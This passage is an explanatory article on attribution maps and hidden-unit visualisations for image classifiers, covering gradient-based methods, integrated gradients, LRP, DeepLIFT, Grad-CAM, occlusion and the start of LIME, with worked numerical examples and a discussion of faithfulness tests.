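# Attribution maps and hidden-unit pictures for image classifiers, and how they are tested on simple datasets

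## What are attribution maps and pictures of hidden units, and why are they hard to check?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "boat" or "horse". Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and store what they learn in millions of numerical weights. People can't tell from those weights why a network gave an answer, so researchers have developed ways to show its workings as pictures. An attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map, is an array with one number per pixel or region that measures how much that part of the image contributed to the score for a class. In colour, it looks like a heat map laid over the photograph. A hidden-unit visualisation, which many authors call feature visualisation, is an image that strongly activates one unit inside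 the network. The image is either generated for this purpose or chosen from a collection.

Both kinds of picture are meant to help people find out whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence, which matters especially when the images are medical scans. They can do this only if they accurately reflect how the network works, and checking that is harder than making the picture.

### From pixels to a class

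A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. The first layer slides a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. This operation is called convolution. The sum is large where the local pattern resembles the filter, so a filter that resembles a vertical edge gives large sums at vertical edges. The sums from all positions form a new grid, called the filter's feature map (or channel). A feature map therefore records both what kind of pattern is present and where it is, as *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps* (2016) points out.

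Usually, a rectifier (ReLU) then replaces every negative value with zero, and pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The next layer runs its own filters over the whole stack of feature maps. After several rounds, the grids are coarse. Each unit now depends on a large patch of the original image and can respond to something as complex as a wheel or a face.

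The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* is typical of the early ones. It has five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others. Fully connected layers come next, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, and the last of them has 1,000 outputs, one per class. Each output is a logit, the network's raw score for that class. A final formula, the softmax, turns the logits S into probabilities:

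P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k), where the sum runs over all classes k.

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. The difference between logits and probabilities matters for explanations because a class's probability can rise with no new evidence for that class. Suppose a network has only two classes, boat and aeroplane, and gives each a logit of 2. The probability of "boat" is 50%. If the aeroplane logit falls to 0, the probability of "boat" rises to 88%, even though the boat logit has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used logits, and much of the later work does too.

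### Which pixels mattered, and what does a unit respond to?

An attribution method takes a network, an image and a class, and returns one number for each input value. This definition comes from *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022), which averages the three values at each pixel for colour images. The resulting map applies only to that image and class. The same method will generally give different maps for "person" and "boat" on the same photograph. Two photographs of the same class can also have quite different maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ships, where the wheelhouse is the best indicator for some and the sails or the bow for others.

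Hidden-unit visualisation is used to find which inputs, in general, activate a chosen part of the network. The part may be a single neuron (one position in one feature map), a whole channel, a logit, or a direction (a weighted combination of several units). *Feature Visualization* (2017), an online article about the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, describes two ways to get the picture. One is to search a dataset for the photographs with the highest activation. The other is to start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the activation is high.

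Simonyan and colleagues used the same network to produce a synthetic picture for each of several classes and a map for each of several photographs. Neither substitutes for the other. A synthetic boat cannot be used to work out whether the hull or the water determined how the network classified a particular photograph. A map shows which part of a photograph counted, but not what about that part counted. A bright patch on a sheep's flank could be there because of the colour, the texture of the wool or the outline of the body, and choosing between them takes further interpretation.

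### Why there is no answer key

In principle, it is easy to test a classifier by comparing its answers with the labels that people gave the images, but no such labels exist for attribution maps. Gevaert and colleagues say this lack of ground truth is why it is so hard to tell which attribution method works best.

If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, each pixel's contribution, measured against an all-zero image, would be its weight times its value. In a deep network, the contributions interact. For example, suppose a toy network's boat score is the larger of two pixel values, and both are 1 in a given image. Hiding the first pixel leaves the score at 1, so the pixel seems to contribute nothing. Revealing only that pixel in a blank image raises the score from 0 to 1, so it seems to contribute everything. A third answer is to split the credit equally between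 the two pixels. The answers differ, even though the function is fully known, because each uses a different definition of "contributed".

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, explains the difficulty by counting equations and unknowns. Attribution methods are commonly required to satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions must sum to the image's score minus the score of a reference image representing "no information". For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives one equation with 50,176 unknowns, so infinitely many maps satisfy it. Defining a pixel's importance by the effect of removing it does not solve the problem either, because the removed pixel has to be replaced with something. If the score then drops, the cause may be the lost evidence or damage to the picture.

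So every method has to make its own choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the main ones, including what counts as the absence of a feature, which reference to compare with, and which altered versions of the image to try. Different choices give different maps. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed. That seems right for cases like the two-pixel network, but some maps are still better than others. A map that brightly colours a pixel the score doesn't depend on is misleading under almost any definition, and several of the tests below build on such cases.

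Pictures of hidden units also have no known correct answer to check them against. One synthetic image in *Feature Visualization* looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. A more varied set of images for the same unit included some without eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this interpretation, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. The first image did activate the unit, but a person who captioned it as a dog-head detector would have been mistaken.

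### Faithful and plausible

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network used, and plausible if it highlights what a person would expect. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, a faithful map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. The distinction has a long history in work on language systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give someone like a judge.

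Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two classifiers on photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and applies a linear rule to the summary. Their scores for "boat" were fairly close, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the boat pictures above the rest) of 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. However, the network's attribution maps lay mostly on the boat, while those of the Fisher vector classifier lay on the water below it.

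If the classifier did recognise boats by their water, the second set of maps was faithful, even though it appears to miss the object, and the fault was in the classifier. There is some evidence besides the maps that the classifier relied on water. Lapuschkin and colleagues, an overlapping team, gave both classifiers a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane", whereas the map for the network still showed positive evidence along the outline of the wreck. One photograph is weak evidence, but it provides a check that a heat map alone cannot.

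Maps from convolutional networks can also fail to separate an object from its surroundings. In *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) used maps from a network trained on ImageNet to draw boxes around objects, and found that the maps confused boats with water, among other things. They then grouped the network's internal patterns into clusters, asked a person to mark the clusters that showed background, and suppressed those. This raised the share of correct speedboat boxes from 42% to 80%. They argue that a label for the whole image cannot teach a network to separate an object from something that always appears with it. The experiment did not test whether removing the water lowered the network's speedboat score, so it leaves open whether the original maps were unfaithful or were faithful to a network that had learned "boat plus water".

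The opposite error, accepting a map that looks right but is wrong, is easier to overlook. An edge detector would trace the hull of a boat neatly without using any information from a classifier. If the classifier relied on the water, the tracing would be a plausible but incorrect explanation of how it classified the image.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made labels of the right evidence, since an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well. Improved performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and make better decisions,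 even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The argument does not depend on the input being text.

### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a handful of public image collections. The sizes below are those that networks commonly receive.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Typical layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | One handwritten digit, centred, on plain black |
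| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | One item of clothing, centred, on plain black |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | One animal or vehicle filling much of a tiny photograph |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | A photograph with one label; the object is often large and near the middle, in natural surroundings |
| PASCAL VOC | Photographs of varying size | 20 | Often several objects, with a box around each |
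| COCO | Photographs of varying size, larger than CIFAR's by far | 80 | Everyday scenes with many objects, and an outline for each |

ImageNet here means the version used in a yearly recognition contest, which has about 1.2 million training images. PASCAL VOC 2007 has 9,963 images, and a single image can contain objects from several classes. For example, almost a third of the boat pictures include a person, and chairs, sofas and dining tables often appear together.

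Here, a dataset is simple to the extent that its images have few pixels and a single, centered object on a plain background. With few pixels, hiding each part of the image in turn takes little compute. With a single object, a map can't highlight the wrong one. Because the object is centered, a blob in the middle of the image will land on it whatever the network did. A plain background removes most of the other evidence the network could use, so a faithful map and a plausible one tend to look alike. They can still differ, for example when the network distinguishes a handwritten 3 from an 8 by the blank gap on the left of the 3, and a faithful map might well mark that empty space.

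MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are simple in all four respects. CIFAR-10 images are small and mostly show one object, but the aeroplanes have real sky behind them, which a network can learn to use. ImageNet images are larger and lack plain backgrounds, but their objects are still often centred. None of the four properties holds reliably in PASCAL VOC or COCO.

### The kinds of test

No one can directly observe what a network used to reach its answer, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, treats every test of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier traced the tests they surveyed to three assumptions: that models which give the same answers reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it gives them similar answers, and that the parts of an input contribute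 independently. They thought these assumptions were nearly impossible to satisfy fully (the two-pixel network violates the third) and proposed asking how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

The main tests of attribution maps are these:

- In visual inspection, a person looks at the map and judges whether it makes sense.
- In a user study, people work with the maps, and the experimenter measures whether they predict the classifier's behaviour or do a task any better.
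- An axiomatic argument proves that a method always has some desirable property, such as completeness.
- A randomisation test compares maps from a trained network with maps from one whose weights or training labels the experimenter has randomised.
- A deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution and records how fast the class score falls; an insertion test adds them to a blank image instead.
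- A remove-and-retrain test deletes the highest-ranked pixels throughout the dataset, trains a new network on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy.
- A test with planted evidence puts a known feature into the data, or restricts the network, so that the experimenter knows what can influence the answer.
- The pointing game counts a hit when the highest point of the map lies on the labelled object.
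- A stability test alters the image very slightly and checks whether the map stays much the same when the score does.

Many tests of attribution maps need a control map made without the trained network, such as random numbers, an edge detector's output or a blob at the image centre. To test pictures of a hidden unit, researchers usually show them to people and ask which of several new photographs will activate the unit most.

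## How does running a network backwards show which pixels mattered?

Backpropagation calculates how a network's output would change if any of the numbers feeding into it changed slightly. It starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's rate of change, following the chain rule of calculus. Training uses the result to adjust the weights. To make an attribution map, the experimenter keeps the weights fixed and carries the calculation back to the pixels. One backward pass gives a number for every pixel, so this takes much less computation than hiding parts of the image one by one.

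### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

The simplest map is the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(I) = w·I + b. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

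The gradient w therefore serves as the weights for this image only. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest absolute value.

A small change to a bright pixel in this map would alter the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Because a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, they used it to seed a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry, which was trained on more than class labels, failed on 29.9%.

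Sensitivity is not the same as contribution, though. Suppose the score is 3a + b, and the two pixels have the values a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, yet the first adds only 0.3 to the score and the second adds 0.9. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value gives these contributions, and this is the method called gradient times input:

attribution of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

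Multiplying a pixel's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel estimates how much the score would change if the pixel were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear score but only first-order for a deep network, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains.

A pixel whose value is zero always gets an attribution of zero. On MNIST the background is zero, so the map can colour only the strokes of the digit. The gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 stays dark even if the network relies on it heavily.

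### What happens at a rectifier

A rectifier outputs zero for any negative input, so a small change to that input doesn't affect the output. When computing the gradient, the backward pass therefore carries a signal through the rectifier only where the forward input was positive. Two other methods change this rule.

Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution to show what pattern in an image activates a chosen unit. It sets the other activations in the unit's layer to zero, then works backward through the layers, passing values through flipped filters and returning each pooled value to the position it came from. At a rectifier, it ignores the forward input and keeps only positive backward signals. Simonyan and colleagues showed that every step except the rectifier step matches the ordinary gradient.

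Guided backpropagation, by Springenberg and colleagues, applies both conditions, so a signal passes only if the forward input and the signal are positive. According to Wang and colleagues, its inventors wanted a method for networks without max-pooling, where deconvolution worked poorly. The table shows what each method passes on in four made-up cases.

| Forward input | Signal arriving from the layer above | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
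|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient column contains true derivatives of the score. In the second row, a unit that counts against the class sends back a negative signal, which the other two methods delete. Wang and colleagues call this inability to identify negative influence a clear drawback.

### Averaging over noise

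Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues, who proposed SmoothGrad, observed that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that a person can't tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, make a map, repeat this with fresh noise, and average:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ M(x + gₙ), where M is any attribution method and each gₙ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

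Sarpong and Commey show that if M is the signed gradient, SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose score for an image is the average of the original network's scores over many noisy copies. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed network. A larger σ gives a steadier map, but the map then describes how the network behaves further from the actual image.

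### Saturation and integrated gradients

A network can depend heavily on a pixel and still have a gradient of zero there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

At x = 0, the rectifier receives 1 and outputs 1, so f(0) = 0. As x increases from 0 to 1, f increases by the same amount. Beyond x = 1, the rectifier outputs 0 and f stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though raising x from 0 to 2 is the only reason the output went from 0 to 1. This is called saturation, and it can also be partial. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

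Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to measure the gradient along the whole route from a reference image x′ to the actual image x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives pixel i the attribution

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a program changes the reference into the image in small steps and computes the gradient at each step. It averages the gradients for each pixel and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the image and the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 steps.

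For the one-input network with x = 2 and reference x′ = 0, four evenly spaced points on the route are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The exact integral gives the same answer, since the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. Completeness holds because f(2) − f(0) is also 1.

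In general, the attributions add up to the total change in the score because each small step along the route changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in the pixel. Adding these terms over all the steps gives the total change, and grouping them by pixel gives the attributions. The only condition is that the network has a gradient at almost every point of the route.

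For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so the average is also w and

IGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′).

With a reference of zero, this is gradient times input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a different result, (x − x′) × w/2, in its discussion of simple models, because its integral contains an extra α. The factor of ½ breaks completeness. For the score 3a + b above, with a black reference, the attributions would add up to 0.6, although the score differs from the reference's by 1.2. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's experiments, since halving every number in a map changes neither its pattern nor the ranking of the pixels, and the paper's general definition of the method is correct.

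### Dividing the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the class score as a quantity to be shared out. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the score. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 30 and −29. The ε-rule therefore adds a small constant to the sum before dividing by it, and the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers.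 Sarpong and Commey report that such mixtures have been more faithful in experiments than any single rule, but they require the experimenter to make more choices.

DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), distributes the difference between an image's score and a reference image's score among the inputs. It runs the network on both images and records every activation. For each unit, it divides the change in output by the change in input and uses the result, called a multiplier, in place of the gradient. In the saturated network, the rectifier's input goes from 1 at the reference to −1 at x = 2, and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The two minus signs in the network's formula cancel, so x receives ½ × 2 = 1. This matches the result from integrated gradients but takes only one backward pass. *Towards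 Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) writes this form of completeness as Σ C(Δxᵢ, Δo) = Δo, where C is an input's contribution and Δo is the change in the output.

Several of these methods give the same result in a ReLU network with no bias terms, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum. In such a network, doubling every pixel value doubles the score, and the gradient is the same at every point between the all-zero image and the actual one. Integrated gradients with a zero reference therefore equals gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Ancona and colleagues that LRP with the ε-rule and DeepLIFT with its standard "Rescale" rule also reduce to gradient times input in this case.

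Real networks do have biases, and the methods differ in what they do with them. In the saturated example, the whole score of 1 at x = 2 comes from the constant in the formula, which gradient times input ignores. A method called FullGrad keeps this part by splitting the score in two:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ.

It then places the convolutional layers' bias terms on the image according to their positions in the feature maps. The biases can matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the bias part alone correctly classified more than 30% of the test images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

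### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network, or from damage caused by altering the image. They require the following properties:

- *Sensitivity*: if the image and the reference differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a non-zero attribution. A pixel on which the function does not depend gets zero.
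- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions.
- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- *Linearity*: if a score is a weighted sum of two networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Symmetry*: two pixels that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the image and the reference, get equal attributions.

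The gradient fails the first of these, as the saturated network shows. LRP and DeepLIFT deal with saturation but fail implementation invariance. Take two small networks with two inputs each:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The networks f and g compute the same function. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives the same values for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Each pair adds up to the correct total of 1. DeepLIFT's results differ because its multipliers depend on the intermediate values, which differ between the two networks.

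*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists DeepLIFT and LRP as failing this axiom. Sarpong and Commey are more lenient, and one of their tables lists DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as satisfying it, but the example shows that the rule does not do so in general. How much the failure matters depends on what the map is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain the input–output function, the failure is a concern because two training runs could reach the same function with different weights and get different maps. But someone who wants to know how this particular network computed its answer might reasonably expect f and g to have different explanations.

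Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing showing that only methods that integrate the gradient along some path satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the second half of sensitivity. They prove that, among methods that use a single path, only the one that follows a straight line always respects symmetry.

Other methods also satisfy all the axioms if they may average over several paths, which weakens this recommendation. The Shapley approach, for example, averages over the orders in which features can be switched on. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path. The Shapley approach gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

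The axioms also leave open which output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a probability, while Adebayo and colleagues use logits. A straight path from a black image to a photograph passes through dim pictures unlike anything in the training data, where the network's gradients may be erratic. Wang and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the score rises steeply early on the path and then levels off, and the gradients on the flat part add noise to the map. One remedy is to count only the steep part. Another, guided integrated gradients, uses a path that avoids large gradients, but it loses the symmetry property that had singled out the straight path.

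### The choice of reference image

The axioms constrain the choice of reference least. Every attribution is a comparison with the reference, and Sarpong and Commey show how much the result can depend on it, using the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. With the reference (1, 0), only the second input differs from its reference value, so it receives the full 1. Both results satisfy completeness.

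For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black reference, and advise checking that the network gives it a score near zero, so that the attributions account for almost all of the image's score. Even with a near-zero score, black is not neutral for every pixel, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′ and so gives any pixel that matches the reference an attribution of exactly zero. With a black reference, the body of a black dog disappears from the map even if the network recognised the dog by its colour. On MNIST, the whole background disappears, as it does with gradient times input.

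Other references have different blind spots. The average ImageNet image is a uniform grey, so grey pixels get no attribution. A heavily blurred copy of the image gives little attribution to smooth areas, which blurring barely changes, and random noise gives a different map each time. Expected gradients averages the attributions over many references, usually drawn from the training images, so each pixel is compared with what typical images have in that position. Some references also depend on the network. Boundary-based integrated gradients, for example, uses the nearest image that the network would classify differently, so it shows what separates the picture from another class.

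Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which a zero reference and a mean reference can give attributions that disagree in sign for most features, even with the same model and input. Sarpong and Commey consider this disagreement a fault only if researchers leave their reference unstated or present the resulting map as the only right one. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it is less help to a doctor who sees a single coloured scan and can't tell what it was compared with.

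### Two networks that differ only in how they encode black

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built an experiment that depends on this choice. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 rectified units on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. No retraining was necessary. They kept all the weights and changed only the biases in the first layer, from b to b − w·m, where m is the shift. The first layer then computes

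w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

which is what it computed before. From there on, the two networks are identical. Both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly, and they give the same scores and have the same gradients for every picture.

Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation met it, but gradient times input did not. If a white pixel and a black pixel both have a gradient of 2, their attributions are 2 and 0 in the first network and 0 and −2 in the second, so the emphasis moves from the digit to the background. The maps from LRP and from integrated gradients with a reference of zero also changed. Integrated gradients with a black reference gave the same map for both networks, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which moved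 from 0 to −1 along with the images.

In a second version, the shift was a checkerboard image. The "black" reference, a uniform image at the lowest pixel value, no longer matched the background of the shifted digits, and the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients map for every reference they tried. They also used a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift designed to make gradient times input produce a chosen map. The network's answers stayed the same throughout.

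A natural reply is that the reference should shift along with the images. If the first network uses x′, the second should use x′ + m. The difference between image and reference is then

(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′,

and since the gradients at corresponding points of the two routes are equal, the maps from integrated gradients must be identical. This works for the checkerboard as well as for the constant shift. On this view, the experiment compared a digit with a black picture in one case and with a white picture in the other, and it would have been odd if the maps had agreed.

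The reply works for integrated gradients. The experiment shows that the meaning of zero depends on how the images are encoded, not that the method is unreliable. Many programs subtract the average colour from each image before classifying it, as Simonyan and colleagues did with their training data, so a reference of all zeros stands for that average rather than for black. Anyone who uses the default reference of zero without checking the encoding may be making a comparison they did not intend. Gradient times input and the standard LRP rules are harder to defend, because they always compare with zero and give the user no reference to change.

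Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which removes a constant shift before it reaches the network, but they note that this doesn't protect against every transformation. Passing their test also doesn't prove that a method is faithful, since guided backpropagation passed even though its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised.

### Stopping at the last convolutional layer

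The methods so far go all the way back to the pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor Grad-CAM stop at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps still record where things are. *Grad-CAM* (2016) presents the method as a way to get a coarse map of the regions that are important for a class from a wide range of convolutional networks. It has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class's logit S with respect to every position in each feature map Aᵏ, and average it over the Z positions of that map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
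2. Multiply each feature map by its average gradient and add the results: Σₖ αₖAᵏ.
3. Replace negative values with zero, which keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose there are two feature maps of four positions each. The first has the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and an average gradient of 0.5. The second has the values 0, 0, 2, 2 and an average gradient of −1. Their sum, weighted by these gradients, is 2, 0, −2, −2. Setting the negative values to zero gives the finished map, 2, 0, 0, 0.

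The older method, CAM, takes its weights directly from the network instead of computing gradients. It needs a network that averages each feature map into a single number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. In such a network, the gradient of the class score at every position of a feature map is that map's weight divided by the number of positions, so Grad-CAM produces the same picture as CAM, apart from a constant factor. Grad-CAM also works on networks with other final layers.

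Grad-CAM maps are smooth and usually easy to read, partly because they contain so little detail. If the last layer has a grid of 14 by 14 and the image is 224 pixels wide, each number covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels before enlargement blurs the edges. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The numbers in a Grad-CAM map do not add up to a difference in scores, so completeness does not apply at the level of pixels.

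The averaging in the first step can also mislead. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 at two positions, and the gradient is 2 at the left position and 0 at the right. The average gradient is 1, so both positions get an attribution of 1, even though a small change at the right position has no effect on the score. Grad-CAM can even mark regions that cannot affect the network's output. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging and multiplies the value at each position by the gradient there, which gives 2 and 0 in this example.

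### Wavelets and transformers

Recent work has extended these methods to other descriptions of an image and to other kinds of network. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) replace pixels with wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of small patterns, each with its own position and scale. The image can be rebuilt exactly from the coefficients, so one more step of backpropagation gives the gradient for each coefficient instead of each pixel. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients can be applied to the coefficients in the same way.

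Kasmi and colleagues' method aims to show which features of a region mattered, as well as where the region was. In their example, the classifier recognises an elephant by its trunk and ears, and the map separates the contributions of fine texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges in the same place. They report that the method matches or outperforms other gradient-based methods on images, sound and three-dimensional data. However, users must still choose a reference for integrated gradients, which is now a set of coefficients.

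Many newer image classifiers are transformers. These cut the image into patches and update each patch with a weighted mixture of information from all of them, a step called attention. The network computes new weights for each image. According to Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, these weights aren't enough to serve as an attribution map, because studies have found that quite different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Attention rollout combines the weights of all the layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for information that stays in its own patch, and multiplies the results together. But it still uses only the attention weights, not the rest of the network.

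Relevance propagation for transformers starts from the class score instead and passes it back through both the attention steps and the ordinary layers between them, keeping the total constant. The original LRP rule has to be changed for this because it divides up a sum of inputs multiplied by fixed weights, whereas attention weights also depend on the image. A new rule has to divide the credit between the information in a patch and the weight that patch received, and many different divisions would add up to the class score. Results proved for simpler networks also may not carry over to transformers. Sarpong and Commey warn that the close relationship between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients holds only under restricted conditions, which exclude attention layers and the skip connections that carry information past a layer.

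## How does hiding parts of an image show which pixels mattered?

A more direct way to test whether a network uses part of an image is to cover that part and run the network again. If the score for "boat" falls when the hull is covered, the hull mattered. This requires no gradients or weights, so it works on any classifier that takes an image and returns a score, including one available only as an online service. It is slower, because a map made by hiding parts can take thousands of runs, while a gradient map takes one backward pass. The experimenter also has to decide how large the hidden parts should be, what to put in their place, and how to divide the credit when several parts work together.

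### A sliding patch

The oldest version is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced along with deconvolution. They placed a grey square over one part of a photograph, recorded the class score, and moved the square along until it had visited the whole image. For a patch P, the result is the drop

Δ(P) = S(x) − S(x with P covered).

The positions of the patch usually overlap, so a program can give each pixel the average drop over all the positions that covered it.

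In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran occlusion on images 224 pixels wide, moving a 64-by-64-pixel patch 8 pixels at a time. This gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the network. Hiding one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. Hiding single pixels would also show very little on a photograph, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information and losing one hardly changes the score.

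Large patches cause clear drops in the score but produce coarse maps. If a network relies on a single pixel, every patch that covers this pixel causes the same drop, and averaging attributes part of that drop to pixels up to 63 places away on either side. The map then shows a blob more than half as wide as the image, fading towards its edges. A smaller patch makes the blob narrower, but it may leave so much of an object visible that the score doesn't fall at all. For example, if a network can recognise a dog by either eye, covering one eye at a time makes both look unimportant.

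### Random hiding and a linear fit

One remedy is to hide several parts at once, in many combinations. LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, does this in four steps:

1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into regions of similar colour, called superpixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the photograph and covers a random selection of regions in each.
3. The network scores every copy.
4. LIME fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which regions are visible.

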